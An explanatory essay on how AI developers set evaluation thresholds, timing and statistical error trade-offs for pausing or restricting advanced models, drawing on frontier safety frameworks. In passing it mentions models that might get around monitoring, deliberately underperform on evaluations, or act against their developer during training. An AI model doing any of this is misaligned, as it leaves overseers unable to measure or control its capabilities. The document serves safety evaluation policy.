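# Choosing evaluation thresholds and timing for holding back advanced AI models

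## What it means to hold a model back because of a test result

An AI developer holds a model back when it pauses the model's training, restricts its use inside the company, delays its release, or limits who gets access until some condition is met. Since 2023, the leading developers have tied this decision to tests for abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as guiding someone through the production of a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. They have also published policies that call for stronger safeguards or a hold when a result passes a stated threshold. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as filters against misuse, monitoring, limits on access, and protection of the model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

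### Testing for a dangerous capability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specific harmful thing, or a harmless stand-in for it. In an invented cybersecurity example, evaluators build a practice copy of a company network, plant a file on an inner server, and give the model a command line, ordinary hacking tools and the instruction to fetch the file. They repeat the attempt twenty times, from a clean start each time, and count the successes. The developer has set a threshold before the test, say twelve successes. If the model succeeds fourteen times, the developer treats it as one that may soon threaten real networks, but if it succeeds only four times, work continues as before.

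The count depends on how hard the evaluators try. A model that fails with a bare instruction may succeed with better prompts, more computation per attempt, extra tools or some further training, and a real attacker would have every reason to try these. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the effort to draw out a model's full ability. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on this kind of policy, says that elicitation takes experienced people with time and resources. Poor elicitation can produce a miss, which is a result below the line for a model that has the dangerous capability. The opposite error is a false alarm, a result above the line for a model that lacks the capability. This can happen when the model has seen similar puzzles in its training data and recalls the answers but can't solve new ones.

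Most tests are also easier than the harm they stand for, so poor performance is better evidence of safety than good performance is of danger. Nobody can run an experiment in which novices try to build a weapon with a model's help, but evaluators can ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. If it answers them worse than a person working without such a model, it would probably make a poor adviser on weapons. The developer has then gone some way to rule out the capability, which means showing with stated confidence that the model lacks it. Good answers prove far less, because answering questions is much easier than getting a novice through months of laboratory work. Developers therefore often act when they can't rule out danger, well before they have proof of it. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had tightened its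 controls on a coming model, Astra, because it "cannot rule out" the highest level of cyber capability in its policy.

### The if-then commitment

The standard way to tie a test result to an action is an if-then commitment. The developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or further development until they are.

The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give him a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to reach the weights. Both conditions are needed because users have repeatedly found jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get around a model's trained refusals, and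 anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot meet the conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it on its servers. To follow this rule, the developer would have to pause development earlier, once there are warning signs that the capability is near.

So the rule needs two thresholds. The danger threshold is the level of capability at which a model is too dangerous without added safeguards. The alert threshold is a test result set low enough that the developer can begin to respond before the model reaches the danger threshold. In the invented network test, the alert threshold would be twelve successes, and the danger threshold would be the ability to break into real companies, which no practice network measures directly.

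People who disagree about AI can accept the same commitment, which is part of its appeal. Those who expect dangerous models next year get a promise of protection, while those who expect them decades from now or never are agreeing to little more than the cost of the tests. The commitment also gives a company a planning target. Anthropic reported that its security teams, among others, had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next set of safeguards before it had a model that needed them.

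The weakness of this form is that it depends on how a company defines X and Y. The company has to translate "able to advise a terrorist" into a test score and "reliably fail" into a specification that an engineer can build to. It can technically keep its commitment by choosing an easy test or judging its own safeguards generously, and it can also change the commitment.

### The frameworks since 2023

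Developers publish these commitments in documents generally called frontier safety frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable current models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since revised them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared on 17 April 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise it again.

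Other companies followed, and by September 2024 sixteen had announced that they would have a framework in time for a summit in France the next year. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation organisation METR, later compared twelve published policies. Nine cover how often to run evaluations, and eight include conditions for halting development. The other four, from Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, had no such conditions at the time, which left their commitments rather weak on what the company would do if a model reached a threshold.

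The three best-known frameworks set similar thresholds under different names. OpenAI has two danger thresholds, High and Critical, in each field it tracks. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may appear at lower levels of capability. Anthropic lists its capability thresholds in a table, with one column for what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do. It introduced this split in February 2026 and does not promise to follow the industry column unilaterally.

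### Where in a model's life the hold falls

How early a developer must hold a model back depends on the harm. Holding it back at release is early enough to prevent misuse by customers, because they can't misuse a model they can't reach. But thieves can steal the weights as soon as they are worth stealing, and a model that acts against its developer's wishes could do damage during training or while the developer's own staff are using it.

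The earliest point at which a developer can hold a model back is during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. The company said its new security requirements came at "great cost and delays to frontier research", which a developer will not readily accept because of a doubtful test.

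The frameworks differ on use inside the company. Once a model reaches the High level for cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before deploying it internally on a large scale. One reason it gives is that a model able to get around monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. Google DeepMind's requirements depend on the type of danger. For a model that outsiders could misuse, it requires deployment safeguards only before external release. If a model could do or greatly speed up AI research, it also requires them before high-risk internal use, since that research happens inside the company. Separately, Google DeepMind also makes adequate security for the model's weights a condition of further development.

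Release is the stage that the public sees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. Eadicicco (2026) covered the essay on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. During such a pause, the model stays on the company's servers, where staff may still use it and thieves may still try to steal it.

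A developer can also release a model but hold back part of it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this with Astra's strongest cyber abilities, and conceded that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to defend themselves. Developers can reduce this problem by giving trusted users more access. Anthropic exempts trusted users from some of the automatic filters it applies to everyone else, and Google DeepMind may let a small group of trusted testers have a model before it finishes the full assessment. Limits on access are the mildest form of holding back and probably the easiest to keep up for long, but they depend on the developer's ability to tell defenders from attackers.

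### Compute, capability or risk

For any of these holds the developer must first decide what quantity to draw the line in. There are three main candidates.

A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation, for instance 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its big advantage is that a developer can work out a model's figure before training starts, without running any evaluations. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, but compute is only a rough guide to capability. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of large AI developers, objects in its *Issue Brief* on thresholds that better algorithms may produce a dangerous model with less compute than people had thought necessary, while evaluators are overwhelmed by large models whose abilities are all benign. OpenAI also wrote in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less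 training than before. The Forum would use compute at most as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

A risk threshold is a limit on the expected harm itself, stated as a probability and a severity, such as no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an incident that kills a thousand people. This would be the natural quantity to use, since the goal is to prevent harm, and aviation regulators do set limits on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can calculate that probability from accident data and from faults that engineers understand well. AI developers have no such record, so they would have to guess how many people would try to misuse a model, how many would get past the safeguards, and how well the rest of society would cope. An estimate built on those guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and a company eager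 to release its model could make the estimate lower without lying.

A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do. OpenAI's High level for biology, for example, is roughly that the model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, and evaluators can test for it today, which they cannot do for risk. The Frontier Model Forum gives these as the reasons capability thresholds have become the usual kind in safety frameworks. The Forum's members write such frameworks, so its brief is partly a defence of their own practice, but its argument about measurability is sound.

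That argument also has a drawback, because it leaves dangers that nobody can yet measure without a threshold. OpenAI tracks an area of capability only if it can build tests whose results closely follow the potential for severe harm. It keeps a separate list of abilities for further research, including deliberate underperformance on evaluations, and the responses it lists for those are looser. Thresholds based only on capability also leave out circumstances. A model is more dangerous when it has access to a company's most sensitive systems, so one of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how much people rely on a model and what it can access, as well as on what it can do.

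In practice, the frameworks use capability to trigger a response, then a rougher judgement of risk to decide whether the model may go ahead. Once a model has reached a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind considers how effective its safeguards are, how widely it plans to deploy the model, and whether equally capable models with few protections are already public. Compute thresholds remain mainly in law, where they define which companies and models a statute covers. Legislators need a figure for this that a court can check. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as update the number.

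### The parts of the rule

Any rule for holding a model back on a test result has five parts, even if the developer hasn't written them all down. One is the measure, which consists of the test and the elicitation used with it. Another is the alert threshold, the score at which the developer starts to act.

The evaluation interval is the longest time, or the largest growth in training, that the developer allows between two rounds of testing. If a model crosses a threshold the day after a test, nobody will know until the next one. The delay between a crossing and its discovery is the detection lag. A short interval keeps the lag small but leaves evaluators less time to do the work well. In October 2024, after finishing one round three days late, Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six, with the stated aim of avoiding rushed elicitation, according to the policy's update log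 (Anthropic, 2026).

The response time is how long the developer needs after an alert to get adequate safeguards working. The lead time is how long it takes after the alert for a model to reach the danger threshold. If the response time is longer than the lead time, the developer must either stop until the promised safeguards are working or continue without them.

The last part is an assumption about how fast models improve, which is needed to convert an alert threshold, a test score, into lead time in weeks or months. Google DeepMind comes close to stating its assumption. It designs its alert thresholds to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment, and it may test more often or move the alert threshold if the rate of progress suggests that its safety buffer has become too small.

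## How a feared harm becomes a line on a test

Ideally, a developer sets an alert threshold, such as the twelve successes in the invented network test, in five steps. It decides what level of risk is unacceptable, describes a scenario in which a model would cause that much harm, works out which capability the scenario needs, finds a test that can stand in for that capability, and picks a score on the test. Each step weakens the link to the harm, so the final score may be only loosely related to it.

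OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical for cybersecurity illustrates these steps well, because the company published its definitions in advance and much of its evidence afterwards.

### From severe harm to a score

OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent severe harm, which by its definition means that thousands of people are killed or gravely injured, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, but OpenAI doesn't say what yearly probability would be low enough. Regulators in older industries usually set such a limit. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a nuclear plant's risk of killing a member of the public in Britain is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Without a figure like this, nobody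 can check later whether a test threshold was strict enough.

The next step is to imagine how a model could do such harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, lists three cyber scenarios. In the first, someone builds an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw, which spreads by itself through a widely used system. The second is the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure. The third is a major intrusion into international finance "with multibillion-dollar consequences". A loss of several billion dollars would be far below OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, so the scenarios already match that definition somewhat loosely. A bigger problem is that the list leaves out every route to disaster that nobody thought of. Koessler and colleagues consider a complete set of scenarios extremely hard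 to draw up for a technology with so many uses, and suggest that companies begin with a few important ones.

A developer can stop here and use the scenario itself as the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls this an outcome-based threshold, in which the developer lists intolerable outcomes and tests whether a model could "uniquely enable" one of them. Meta's framework works this way. An outcome-based threshold stays closer to the harm, but because of the word "uniquely", a model passes if people could already do the same damage with something else.

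OpenAI then defines the capability at two levels, Critical and High. A model is Critical if, with no human help, it can find zero-day flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. Zero-day flaws are ones the software's makers don't know about yet, so no fix exists, and hardened systems have extra protections against attack. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal. The High threshold is lower and covers an increase in the kinds of attack that already happen, rather than the unprecedented kind of threat that Critical covers. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and use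 of flaws that matter in real operations.

These definitions leave out the attackers, safeguards and defenders that the scenarios also depend on. They also use imprecise adjectives. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", and the distinction between High and Critical depends partly on the difference between "reasonably hardened" and "hardened".

ExploitBench, one of the benchmarks OpenAI used, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that repairs it, and must write a working exploit. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort. But this measures only half of the first condition, because the benchmark supplies the flaw and a real attacker would have to find it. Memorization may also have raised the score. In one task Astra failed to exploit the supplied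 flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from its training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second version with 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days it had discovered during the test.

OpenAI came closest to testing the capability itself in a trial on a browser and an operating system, both hardened and widely used. Astra had the source code and ordinary research tools, and OpenAI's experts could supervise but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours, it had also found a way to raise its privileges on the operating system. This is strong evidence, but it covers only two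 systems and doesn't include a test on a power grid or a bank.

Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on a much wider range of targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but none in the hardest class. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". On a strict reading of OpenAI's conditions, that would keep the model below Critical. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access, which may explain part of the gap between their results. They may also have meant different things by "hardened".

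The last step is to choose a score, but OpenAI skipped this step for cybersecurity. The system card has no pass mark for any cyber benchmark. OpenAI instead looked at all the evidence and judged that Astra met the threshold.

For biology, OpenAI has pass marks, which it calls indicative thresholds. One test has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. On such questions, 36 virologists averaged 22%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of their scores. Astra scored 56%. This is a reasonable way to compare a model with virologists, but OpenAI defines the High threshold in biology in terms of help for novices, and that definition gives no reason to choose the 80th percentile of experts over, say, the 50th. For three of its new tests for Critical biology, OpenAI relied mainly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it concedes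 that setting a threshold for these tests "is difficult".

Even with a fixed threshold, the result can depend on how evaluators count refusals. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, below the threshold of 80%, but it refused to answer many of them. If refusals count as correct answers, its score is 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure because a refusal shows that the model is unwilling to answer, not that it is unable.

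### Skills that come first

A test score measures danger only indirectly, and safeguards take time to build, so a developer should set the alert threshold below the score it would expect from a dangerous model. How far below depends on how quickly models are improving and how long the developer needs to respond.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are still behind the leaders, asks a developer to publish "early warning thresholds", scores below which the developer is confident that a model lacks a dangerous capability. It also asks for "hazardous capability indicators", the developer's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. The developer should assume that a model scoring around the indicators has the capability, but it can't tell whether a model scoring between the thresholds and the indicators has it.

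The best tasks for an early warning are ones that the dangerous capability requires. Under METR's template, evaluators look for tasks that an AI with the capability would almost certainly be able to do, then show that the model fails them even after a serious effort to get it to succeed, including further training on the task. If an attack on a power company requires finding flaws in its control software, a model that can't find flaws in software can't carry out the attack. Success at the task proves much less, since it removes only one obstacle to the attack.

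Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, develops this into a general scheme in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025). It defines precursory capabilities as "but for" skills, without which a model could not perform a certain action. It arranges them in a causal sequence from basic skills to the red line, so each new one shows that the model is closer to unacceptable risk. The scheme builds on two papers. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) traces the idea to nuclear safety, where engineers use event trees, diagrams of the successive events that can follow from a first fault. Pistillo's *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (2025) argues for more fine-grained safety policies, for which precursory capabilities would supply the extra triggers. Apollo also wants developers to tell government AI safety institutes about a precursor as soon as they identify it, before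 they deploy the model.

ExploitBench's scoring closely resembles such a sequence. A model earns credit for reaching the faulty code, then for causing a crash or other abnormal behaviour, gaining limited control over the program's memory, reading and writing anywhere in that memory, and finally running code of its own. A developer that tracks these partial scores from one model to the next can see the final ability coming before any model completes an exploit.

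OpenAI has acted on an early sign of this type. In a capture-the-flag exercise, where the player breaks into practice systems to retrieve hidden strings of text, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach High. Only about two months after that warning, in February 2026, the company deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity.

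Apollo's scheme has two weak points. First, a precursor skill gives warning only if a model can't cause the harm without it, and the sequences people draw up tend to follow the way a human expert learns. A model might develop differently. OpenAI pointed out in December 2025 that models able to work longer on their own were making brute-force attacks possible, which depend more on persistence than insight. If so, a model could lack a skill on the list and still be dangerous. Second, the sequence gives the order of the skills but not the time between them. A model could acquire the last three in a single training run, and then the finer steps would add no lead time.

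### Numbers and words

Most danger thresholds are described in words, but OpenAI's threshold for Critical self-improvement uses a number. A model reaches that level if it causes a generational improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and if this pace lasts for several months. This is unusually precise for a safety framework, but OpenAI itself calls it a "lagging indicator". By the time the company could confirm that a model had crossed the line, progress would already have been five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. OpenAI offers an alternative "leading indicator", which is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". That could give a much earlier warning, but people could argue for a long time about whether a particular model qualified.

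A numerical threshold is useful mainly because it is hard to reinterpret once the result is in. If a company has promised to act at 60% and the model scores 65%, everyone can see that it should act. But a number is tied to a particular test, and tests can become obsolete. OpenAI has retired both of the tests it used to assess High cyber capability because its models had come close to the maximum score and the tests no longer told them apart. A threshold described in words still applies when the tests change, but it leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it.

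OpenAI compromises by using numerical thresholds as warnings and written descriptions of capabilities as the standard for the final decision. It runs automated tests with indicative thresholds on every model covered by its framework. The results go to an internal group of senior staff, which may ask for a "deep dive", such as a study in a real laboratory or an assessment by outside experts. The group then uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether the model has reached the capability described in the framework. This is probably better than letting the decision depend only on a score that everyone knows is a rough proxy. But an outsider with all the scores still couldn't predict the decision or show that it was wrong.

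Most companies publish even less that an outsider could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds for danger. Most rely on phrases like "meaningful uplift" (extra help to an attacker) without saying how much help is meaningful. Thresholds for the safeguards are vaguer still. No company scored above 10% for stating a measurable target, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

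At least one company, xAI, set specific numerical capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version of August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

These marks need some care, partly because the study comes from SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter risk management and helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. Companies also get credit for having a commitment, whatever its quality, so a precise threshold would score well even if it were far too lax. The low marks are good evidence that the thresholds are vague, but they can't show whether the thresholds are too high or too low.

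### Neither below nor above

Vague thresholds matter because models so far have not passed them quickly and by a wide margin. In February 2026, after two and a half years with its policy, Anthropic wrote that pre-set capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company remained substantially unsure whether they had passed it.

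Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests mostly measure knowledge, so passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. To find out, Anthropic supported a large trial in a real laboratory. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

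In METR's terms, these models are above the early warning scores, but nobody can tell whether they have reached the hazard. The template's rule for that case is to act as if they had. Anthropic did so by putting the stricter safeguards in place. OpenAI likewise treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, while noting that further laboratory studies could change that conclusion. Astra scored above the line on three of four tests for High, two of which may be too easy by now.

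Precaution deals with the company's own model, but it has a drawback that Anthropic hadn't expected. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would be a public event, with evidence strong enough to persuade competitors and governments to act as well. "We can't be sure that it isn't dangerous" is a good enough reason for a company to add safeguards to its own product, but a weak argument for asking a whole industry to do so. This was one of the reasons Anthropic gave for restructuring its policy.

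The zone is narrower in some fields than in others. OpenAI announced its doubt about Astra's cyber capability on 7 August 2026 and had concluded by 1 September that the model was over the line. It could decide that quickly because an exploit either works or it doesn't, and a tester can try one on a real browser in a closed laboratory without hurting anyone. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon. Testing there has to stop several steps short of the harm, so more tests of the same sort may never settle whether a model is over the line.

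### Estimating the risk itself

An obvious response to these losses is to skip the intermediate steps and limit the risk directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue for this. A capability threshold can be in the wrong place because the capability turns out to be harmless or because the developer overlooked a worse one, whereas a limit on expected deaths or damage applies to the harm people care about. A risk limit also uses the same unit in every field. A company with separate capability thresholds for biology and cybersecurity may be accepting ten times as much risk in one as in the other without knowing it. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

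Their argument sometimes favours less caution. They think companies that set capability thresholds mostly consider whether a model could contribute to a disaster and pay little attention to how likely that is. This can make a threshold too strict, for example when few attackers could get access to the model or society has already improved its defences.

The reply is that the data are lacking, and that the risk models and expert opinion used instead are least reliable for rare and extreme events. The necessary knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their AI models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them.

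A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how serious this is. Suppose N people a year make a serious attempt at a mass-casualty attack with a model's help, a share s of them get past the safeguards, and the model's help turns a failure into a success with probability u. For small values, the added risk per year is about

N × s × u.

If attackers make ten attempts a year and one in ten gets past the safeguards, N × s is 1 and the added risk equals u. If society accepts a risk of one in a hundred per year, the capability threshold belongs where the model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point. But nobody knows N. If it is 1, the threshold rises to ten percentage points, and if it is 100, it falls to a tenth of a point. The limit of one in a hundred is also extremely generous. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident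 with a thousand deaths ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and country. If the limit were one in a million and N × s were still 1, u would have to be below one in a million. No evaluation of a model could show that, so the developer would have to get the reduction from its safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues would keep capability thresholds. They recommend that a company define an acceptable level of risk, model the main routes to harm, and use the result to help set the capability threshold. The company would then rely mainly on that threshold, because it can test whether a model has reached it. They also suggest giving the separate stages of a scenario to separate assessors, which makes it harder to produce a conveniently low estimate. For a biological attack, one assessor could estimate how much a model helps with the idea, another how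 much it helps with getting the materials, and so on up to the release of the biological agent.

This seems right even if the estimates are poor. A company that writes down its N, s and u gives critics specific estimates to dispute, and it may find that its threshold depends much more on a guess about attackers than on its test results.

By the end of 2025, no developer had published such a derivation. Stelling and colleagues found no framework that stated an acceptable risk as a probability combined with a severity, and none that properly justified in advance the belief that its thresholds and safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. A few companies put a figure on the harm. For misuse, xAI's figure starts at more than a hundred deaths or a billion dollars of damage, far below OpenAI's. Neither company's framework explains how the company chose its figure.

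## Misses and false alarms in a single evaluation

Any alert threshold will clear some dangerous models (misses) and hold back some safe ones (false alarms). Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common. The best threshold depends on how bad each error is and on the probability, before testing, that the model is dangerous.

### The two error rates

Suppose a test has 40 tasks, and a safe model solves each one independently with probability 0.3, while a dangerous model does so with probability 0.6. The safe model solves 12 tasks on average and the dangerous one 24. Scores vary by chance around those averages, so the two ranges overlap. Real models don't come in only two kinds, but the same trade-off between misses and false alarms appears in any real test.

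A model that solves each of n tasks with probability p solves exactly k of them with probability

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n. For the false alarm rate, add up these probabilities for a safe model over every score at or above the threshold. For the miss rate, add them up for a dangerous model over every score below it.

| Alert at | False alarms | Misses |
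|---|---|---|
| 16 solved | 11.5% | 0.3% |
| 18 solved | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| 20 solved | 0.6% | 7.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 20 to 16 makes misses about twenty times rarer and false alarms about eighteen times more common.

The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the chance that a particular alarm is false, which also depends on how common dangerous models are. If one model in a hundred is dangerous and the threshold is 18, about three alarms in four are false, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, more than three alarms in four are real with the same test and threshold.

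### What each error costs

Let F be the cost of delaying a safe model for nothing, and M the cost of a miss, over and above the delay that would have prevented it. Let p now stand for the probability, given everything the developer knows, that the model is dangerous. Holding the model back has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and letting it go ahead has an expected cost of p × M. Holding back is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

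p > F / (F + M).

If a miss does twenty times as much harm as a needless delay, the developer should hold back any model whose probability of being unsafe is above 1/21, or just under 5%. That includes a model that is fifteen times as likely to be safe as unsafe, since its probability of being unsafe is about 6%.

To use this rule, the developer has to turn a test score into a probability, and for that it needs a prior, the probability of danger it would have given before the test. Bayes' rule combines the two most simply in odds, the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety. In the 40-task example,

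odds after the test = odds before × (0.6/0.3)^k × (0.4/0.7)^(40 − k).

Each additional task a model solves multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by 3.5. With a prior of 10%, a model that solves 17 tasks has a 3.6% probability of being dangerous, and one that solves 18 has an 11.6% probability. So if M is twenty times F, the alert threshold should be 18 tasks. With the same ratio, the threshold should be 20 if the prior is only 1%, and 16 if it is 50%.

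Nobody knows the ratio of M to F accurately, but in this example it has little effect on the best threshold. If a miss is a hundred times as bad as a delay instead of twenty times, the best threshold at a 10% prior moves only from 18 to 16. People who disagree widely about this ratio can still roughly agree on the threshold, provided the test separates safe models from dangerous ones as well as this one does.

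The prior is a bigger problem, because a company eager to release its model can choose a low one. The prior should at least take the previous model into account. If that model came close to the threshold and the new one is clearly better, a prior of 1% is hard to defend.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has been shown"

Some rules require a developer to act when it cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, and others only when it has shown that the model has one. Suppose "shown" means the probability that the model has the capability is above 95%, and "ruled out" means it is below 5%. With a prior of 50%, a score of 15 or less on the 40-task test rules out the capability, a score of 21 or more shows it, and a score from 16 to 20 does neither.

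A developer that acts when it can't rule out danger therefore acts at 16 and misses 0.3% of dangerous models, while one that waits for proof acts at 21 and misses 13%. Under the cost rule, waiting for 95% certainty makes sense only if a needless delay is nineteen times as bad as a miss. Few people would defend that ratio for a weapon of mass destruction, so the stricter standard, "cannot rule out", is also the better one for severe harms.

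In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards without having decided whether the model needed them, and said it might remove or adjust them if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. In its accompanying report, Anthropic said it applied the safeguards because Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on the key evaluations.

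In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but treated whether it could confidently rule this out as a separate question. A developer that acts only on its best guess about whether a model has crossed the threshold is in effect setting p at 50%, and so treats a miss as no worse than a needless delay.

A temporary or partial hold has a small F, so a low probability of danger is enough to justify it. When OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra in August 2026, it paused only the internal activities with the model that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It also restricted the model's network and tool access and monitored every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. If OpenAI had waited for the firmer conclusion it reached on 1 September, Astra would have gone without these controls for most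 of August.

### Noise, correlated tasks and short tests

The 40-task example assumes that the developer knows how safe and dangerous models perform. In practice it sees one score and has to estimate the ability behind it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random sample from all the tasks that evaluators could have written. The standard error of a score s on n independent pass-or-fail tasks is then

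√(s × (1 − s) / n),

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For a model that solves 18 of 40 tasks, or 45%, the interval runs from about 30% to 60%. Those are the success rates of the safe model and the dangerous one, so a score in the middle leaves the developer with little more than its prior.

For short tests, even this interval is too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true ability they knew. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when a model solves nothing, because it gives a standard error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older method that works well on small samples. For a model that fails all 40 tasks, the Wilson interval still reaches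 almost 9%. Forty failures therefore don't rule out a capability that an attacker needs to work only once, because if the true success rate per attempt were that high, an attacker who could try fifty times would almost certainly succeed.

Related tasks make the error larger. A model may solve or fail every task about a piece of software, depending on whether it understands that software. Miller recalculated the standard errors for three public benchmarks whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. The corrected errors were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times those calculated as if the questions were independent. In an extreme version of the 40-task test, the tasks come in ten groups of four, and a model solves either all of a group or none of it. The test then provides only as much information as ten independent tasks. With an alert at 20, false alarms rise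 from 0.6% to 15% and misses from 7% to 17%.

Running each task several times averages out chance variation in the model's answers, but not the variation that comes from which tasks the evaluators chose. In Miller's example, where the difficulty of the questions is spread evenly, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes a coding experiment with 36 tasks that had the same limit. The smallest difference in correctness it could reliably detect was between 3 and 21 percentage points, depending on the model, and only more tasks would have made that difference smaller.

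Tests with few tasks are a particular problem when a developer wants to argue that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, calculates how many tasks are needed to detect a given difference with 80% probability. By the standard formula, distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 50% one takes nearly 400 tasks per model. Running both models on the same tasks reduces the number, because a task that is easy for one model tends to be easy for the other. But the most realistic tests of dangerous capability often have only a few dozen tasks, so "no significant difference from the previous model" is weak evidence of safety.

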